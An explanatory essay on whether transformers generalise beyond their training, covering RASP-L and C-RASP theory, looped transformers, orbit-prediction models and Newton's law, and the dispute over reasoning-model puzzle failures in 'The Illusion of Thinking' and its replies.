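Transformers sometimes apply a method to inputs much longer than any in training. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou et al., 2023) proposes a way to predict when this will happen. It uses RASP-L, a small programming language with no loops or branches, whose operations a transformer can easily carry out on inputs of any length. The paper conjectures that a transformer trained on short inputs will probably succeed on longer ones if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length.

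*Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) reports that models can generalise to longer inputs than they were trained on when counting, finding the most common item, sorting, and copying a sequence without repeated items. Addition, parity, and copying a sequence with repeated items are hard to learn in a way that generalises to longer inputs.

The difference between the two copying tasks comes from whether letters repeat. To copy K, B, T, a model can take the last letter it wrote, find it in the original, and write the letter that follows. In K, B, K, T, the letter K is followed by B in one place and T in the other. The rule then gives two possible answers after K, so the model has to keep track of its position.

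This pattern seems to depend on whether the solution that a transformer learns most easily from short inputs also works for long ones. Neither difficulty for humans nor a shortage of training examples explains it. Most people would find it easier to say whether a list contains an odd number of 1s than to sort it, and researchers can generate as many training examples of parity as they like. Zhou and colleagues used their conjecture to rewrite tasks in more suitable formats, achieving the first strong length generalisation on addition and parity by transformers trained from scratch.

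*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang et al., 2024) proves part of the conjecture using C-RASP, a related language based on counting. It shows that transformers will generalise to longer inputs on any task that a C-RASP program can solve. The paper also reports tests on simple automata, all of which transformers can imitate in theory. Transformers did well on longer inputs for the automata that C-RASP can express and poorly for the others.

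The theorem assumes an idealised form of learning. As *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) explains, the theorem applies to a series of transformers trained on longer and longer inputs, and shows that they eventually learn the same algorithm. A real model trains only up to some fixed length, which may be too short. In September 2026, *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) still described C-RASP as the most predictive account available, although C-RASP has several unsolved problems.

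Models do better on some of the harder tasks when they can vary the number of steps they take. Repeating a short RASP-L program solves addition, parity and general copying, with more repetitions for longer inputs. In the 2024 experiments on looped transformers, models that repeated their layers in this way generalised to longer inputs better than the other methods tested. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast between small models trained on puzzles. One model solved 84%, 84% and 75% of puzzles at sizes 8, 9 and 10, all outside its training range. GPT-2 solved 21 to 25% of the puzzles used to check its training and none outside the training range. These results connect the depth claim to the generalisation claim more directly than most, because a network with a fixed number of layers can't take more steps when the input gets longer.

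### Orbits without gravity

A model can also generalise well on the task it was trained for and still lack knowledge that would help with related tasks. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton then explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet,

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Newton's law also covers falling objects, tides and much else that Kepler's ellipses don't.

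In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer trained on planets' orbits would infer the forces behind them. They trained a model with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is the maximum.

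The researchers then trained the model a little further to predict the force on a planet. This should have been easy if the model already worked with masses and distances, but its predictions were poor even for our own solar system. In a larger test, they used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was

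$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$$

which doesn't even include the distance. When the researchers instead trained a comparison model on the true masses, positions and velocities, the program recovered Newton's law every time.

The strange formulas show that the model's predictions don't follow Newton's law, but not that the model contains five laws of its own, because a program that searches for formulas will always return one. The original task also didn't require the model to work out forces, since continuing an ellipse is enough to predict the next position.

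Vafa and colleagues found something similar when they further trained models that predict Othello moves to output the whole board. The boards often contained errors but still allowed exactly the right set of legal moves. The models had apparently reconstructed only enough of the board to predict legal moves. Nanda's probes, by contrast, could read almost the whole board from Othello-GPT's activity. A network may therefore contain information that it doesn't readily use when trained on a new task.

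*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure with orbits to the model's design. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own random starting vector, so the model had to learn from the data which bins were next to each other. Liu's team found that the model had learned this only roughly. Without accurate distances, a model can't calculate a force that depends on $r^2$.

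They therefore gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added some noise during training to make it more robust. This model learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When they also limited its attention to the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of Newton's forces. The reason is that over a short interval $\Delta t$, a planet's next position is approximately

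$$\vec r(t+\Delta t) \approx 2\,\vec r(t) - \vec r(t-\Delta t) + \vec a(t)\,\Delta t^2$$

where $\vec a$ is the acceleration that the force produces. A model that receives only the last two positions has to work out the acceleration, while a model with a long record can fit a curve and extend it.

So the same kind of network can learn either regularity, depending on which one its inputs make useful. But Liu's team already knew Newton's law when they decided to limit the model's attention, so their result doesn't show that a network would discover an unknown law.

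### The puzzles in "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, a paper by Apple researchers started a public dispute about whether reasoning models generalise. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested these models on puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules.

| Puzzle | Task | Moves in the shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move $n$ disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | $2^n - 1$ |
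| Checker Jumping | Swap $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers in a row with one empty space | $(n+1)^2 - 1$ |
| River Crossing | Ferry $n$ actors and their agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for $n = 3$ |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks | Depends on the arrangement |

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. On the smallest puzzles, versions without long reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but above a certain size every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, this drop began at seven or eight disks. Close to that point, the models also began writing shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left.

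Two other findings seemed even more damaging. When the researchers put the solution method in the prompt, so that a model only had to carry it out, accuracy in the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. And Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest this is because River Crossing puzzles of that size are rarer on the web. If they are right, the lookup-table theory would predict this result.

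The collapse is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a model follows the correct method but makes a mistake on 1% of moves and never corrects it. Its success rate on $n$ disks would be $0.99^{2^n-1}$, which is 73% for five disks, 28% for seven, 8% for eight and 0.6% for nine. Accuracy collapses within a few disks because each disk roughly doubles the number of moves, even though the method and the error rate stay the same.

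In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles. Accuracy often fell by more than 50% beyond some level of complexity. They interpret abrupt failure as a sign of heuristics because they assume that real algorithmic reasoning would get worse gradually. The calculation for the Tower of Hanoi shows that this assumption is wrong for puzzles whose solutions grow exponentially. They also found that improvement on one family of puzzles did not carry over to others, which is better evidence for separate, task-specific skills.

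### Output limits and impossible crossings

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply published within days, Lawsen (2025) blamed the failures on the design of the experiments. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, yet Shojaee and colleagues had marked models wrong for failing to solve such puzzles. Lawsen also argued that long solutions ran into output limits, and cited one that a model cut short "to avoid making this too long". When he asked for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, several models usually wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials.

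The objection that some River Crossing puzzles were unsolvable was correct, and the revised version of *The Illusion of Thinking* leaves those puzzles out. But the models had already begun to fail on the puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved.

Output limits explain much less. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks. Most models collapsed before nine disks, where the solution takes only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen argues that the models cut their answers short before reaching the limit. However, Shojaee and colleagues report that with ten disks, the first wrong move typically came within the first 100 of about 1,000 moves. Stopping early would leave moves out, so it doesn't explain why the models made illegal ones.

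The program is also ambiguous evidence. It shows that the models can state a method for any number of disks, but the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so they may have memorised the code. A model that can write a general procedure may also be unable to carry it out.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves at a time so that the model didn't have to give one long answer. It still struggled at around eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi. Two copies of the model working together did worse, struggling from four disks and often moving the same disks back and forth.

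Their results for River Crossing were very different. Gemini solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs when the boat held four people, but often failed with four or five pairs when it held three. With a boat for four, a simple routine always works. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is across. Nobody is separated from their own agent, and 100 pairs take 197 crossings. With a boat for three, the pairs have to split up, and the solver must search for a safe order.

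These results are hard to explain by the puzzles' rarity or the number of steps they take. A puzzle with 100 pairs must be much rarer on the web than one with four, and its solution is far longer. Gemini solved the puzzles where it could repeat a simple rule and failed on those where it had to search. People would probably also find the first kind easy and the second kind hard.

### A few hard positions

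In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) examined more closely how newer models, including GPT-5.2 and o4-mini, go wrong. They put the best strategy in the prompt and asked for each move separately, showing the model only the current position, so an earlier mistake in the text could not mislead it.

In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any move. In Checker Jumping, it made almost no errors in most positions, but once there were at least 12 checkers of each colour, it was wrong more than half the time in a few. GPT-5.2 showed a similar pattern with 15 checkers of each colour, though different models had trouble with largely different positions.

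Asking the same question several times and taking the most common answer can remove occasional errors. If each answer is wrong 8% of the time, a majority of nine independent answers is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. But if each is wrong 60% of the time, and the wrong answers agree, the majority is wrong 73% of the time. Voting therefore works for the Tower of Hanoi, where Meyerson and colleagues used it successfully in 2025, but often fails in Checker Jumping.

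Pushkin and Abbé had more success when they let the model plan eight moves ahead from a hard position and combined several overlapping plans. With this method, GPT-5.2 solved Checker Jumping with 17 checkers of each colour, which takes 323 moves, in 80% of attempts. With 13 of each colour, o4-mini's success rate rose from zero to 76%.

The hard positions are some of the better behavioural evidence that the models use a collection of rules. A single procedure should work about equally well in every position, and if some positions were more confusing than others, we would expect different models to have trouble with the same ones. Each model's errors cluster in different places, which looks more like gaps between learned rules. The gaps were small, though, and the model could often overcome them with more context. Pushkin and Abbé ran GPT-5.2 and o4-mini at a low reasoning setting, so these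 models might have made fewer such errors if they had reasoned for longer.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Puzzles with hundreds of moves are hard for people too. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, November 2026) tested models on 544 questions that most people can answer, arranged in groups of four close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

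The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently, over repeated tries and all the variants in a group. The weakest model scored about 80 percentage points lower when it had to be right consistently than when it had to be right at least once.

Some of the drop is simple arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right 89% of the time and sixteen in a row 61% of the time. A score of 86% therefore doesn't show that the models had memorised one variant and couldn't handle the next. Given several tries, each of the five best models solved every group of questions at least once, so they had the ability but didn't always apply it.

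The results support the prediction that difficulty for people is a poor guide to what models get wrong, since models at this level also help to prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. But the results don't fit the rest of the pattern-matching prediction very well. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and additional reasoning helped much less with it than with text. A model that misreads the picture will get the answer wrong however well it reasons afterwards. Counting mugs without steam doesn't need a long chain of dependent steps, and it combines two very common skills.

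The test also doesn't measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Kelly and colleagues built each group from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries, and they favoured questions on which a failure would look absurd. This is a sensible way to find weak points, but it makes models look less reliable than a random sample of easy questions would.

### Can enough training make everything familiar?

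Companies could respond to such failures by training on more kinds of tasks until few are unfamiliar, but the number of whole problems quickly becomes too large to cover. For multiplication, there are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, and GPT-3 could train on most of them, but there are $8.1 \times 10^{15}$ ordered pairs of eight-digit numbers.

Training data can cover the parts of tasks much more easily than whole tasks. Long multiplication uses only 100 products of two digits, together with some additions and carries. If 99% of the parts that occur in practice are familiar, a task with 100 parts contains only familiar ones 37% of the time. At 99.9%, this rises to 90%. Broader training could therefore make models succeed at much longer tasks without changing how they generalise. Someone who saw only the scores might easily think the models had learned a general procedure.

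But familiar parts are not enough if the model can't combine them. GPT-3 had been trained on all the digit products it needed for larger multiplications and still got the answers wrong. Pushkin and Abbé got long solutions partly because an ordinary program kept track of the position and prompted the model for one move at a time. A model that reliably does this for itself, for tasks of any length, is carrying out a general procedure, even if each move comes from a learned pattern, so we can no longer infer much about its limits from the lookup-table theory.

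People depend on familiarity too. In a well-known reasoning test, people see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that a vowel always has an even number on its back. The answer is A and 7, but most people get it wrong. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox gave students a problem with the same logic, but about whether people in a bar were old enough to drink beer, and about three quarters solved it. Similarly, William Chase and Herbert Simon reported in 1973 that chess masters could remember a position from a real game after seeing it for a few seconds, but did little better than beginners when the pieces were placed at random.

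All of this is compatible with Cunningham's theory, which is that unfamiliarity harms models more than people. A fair test would involve teaching people and models the rules of chmess in the same way, giving them similar practice, and comparing how much worse each plays than at ordinary chess. The tasks also have to be chosen fairly. A test built from questions that people sometimes get wrong and models find easy, such as mental arithmetic with large numbers, would make people look unreliable, much as *Humanity's First Exam* does for models.
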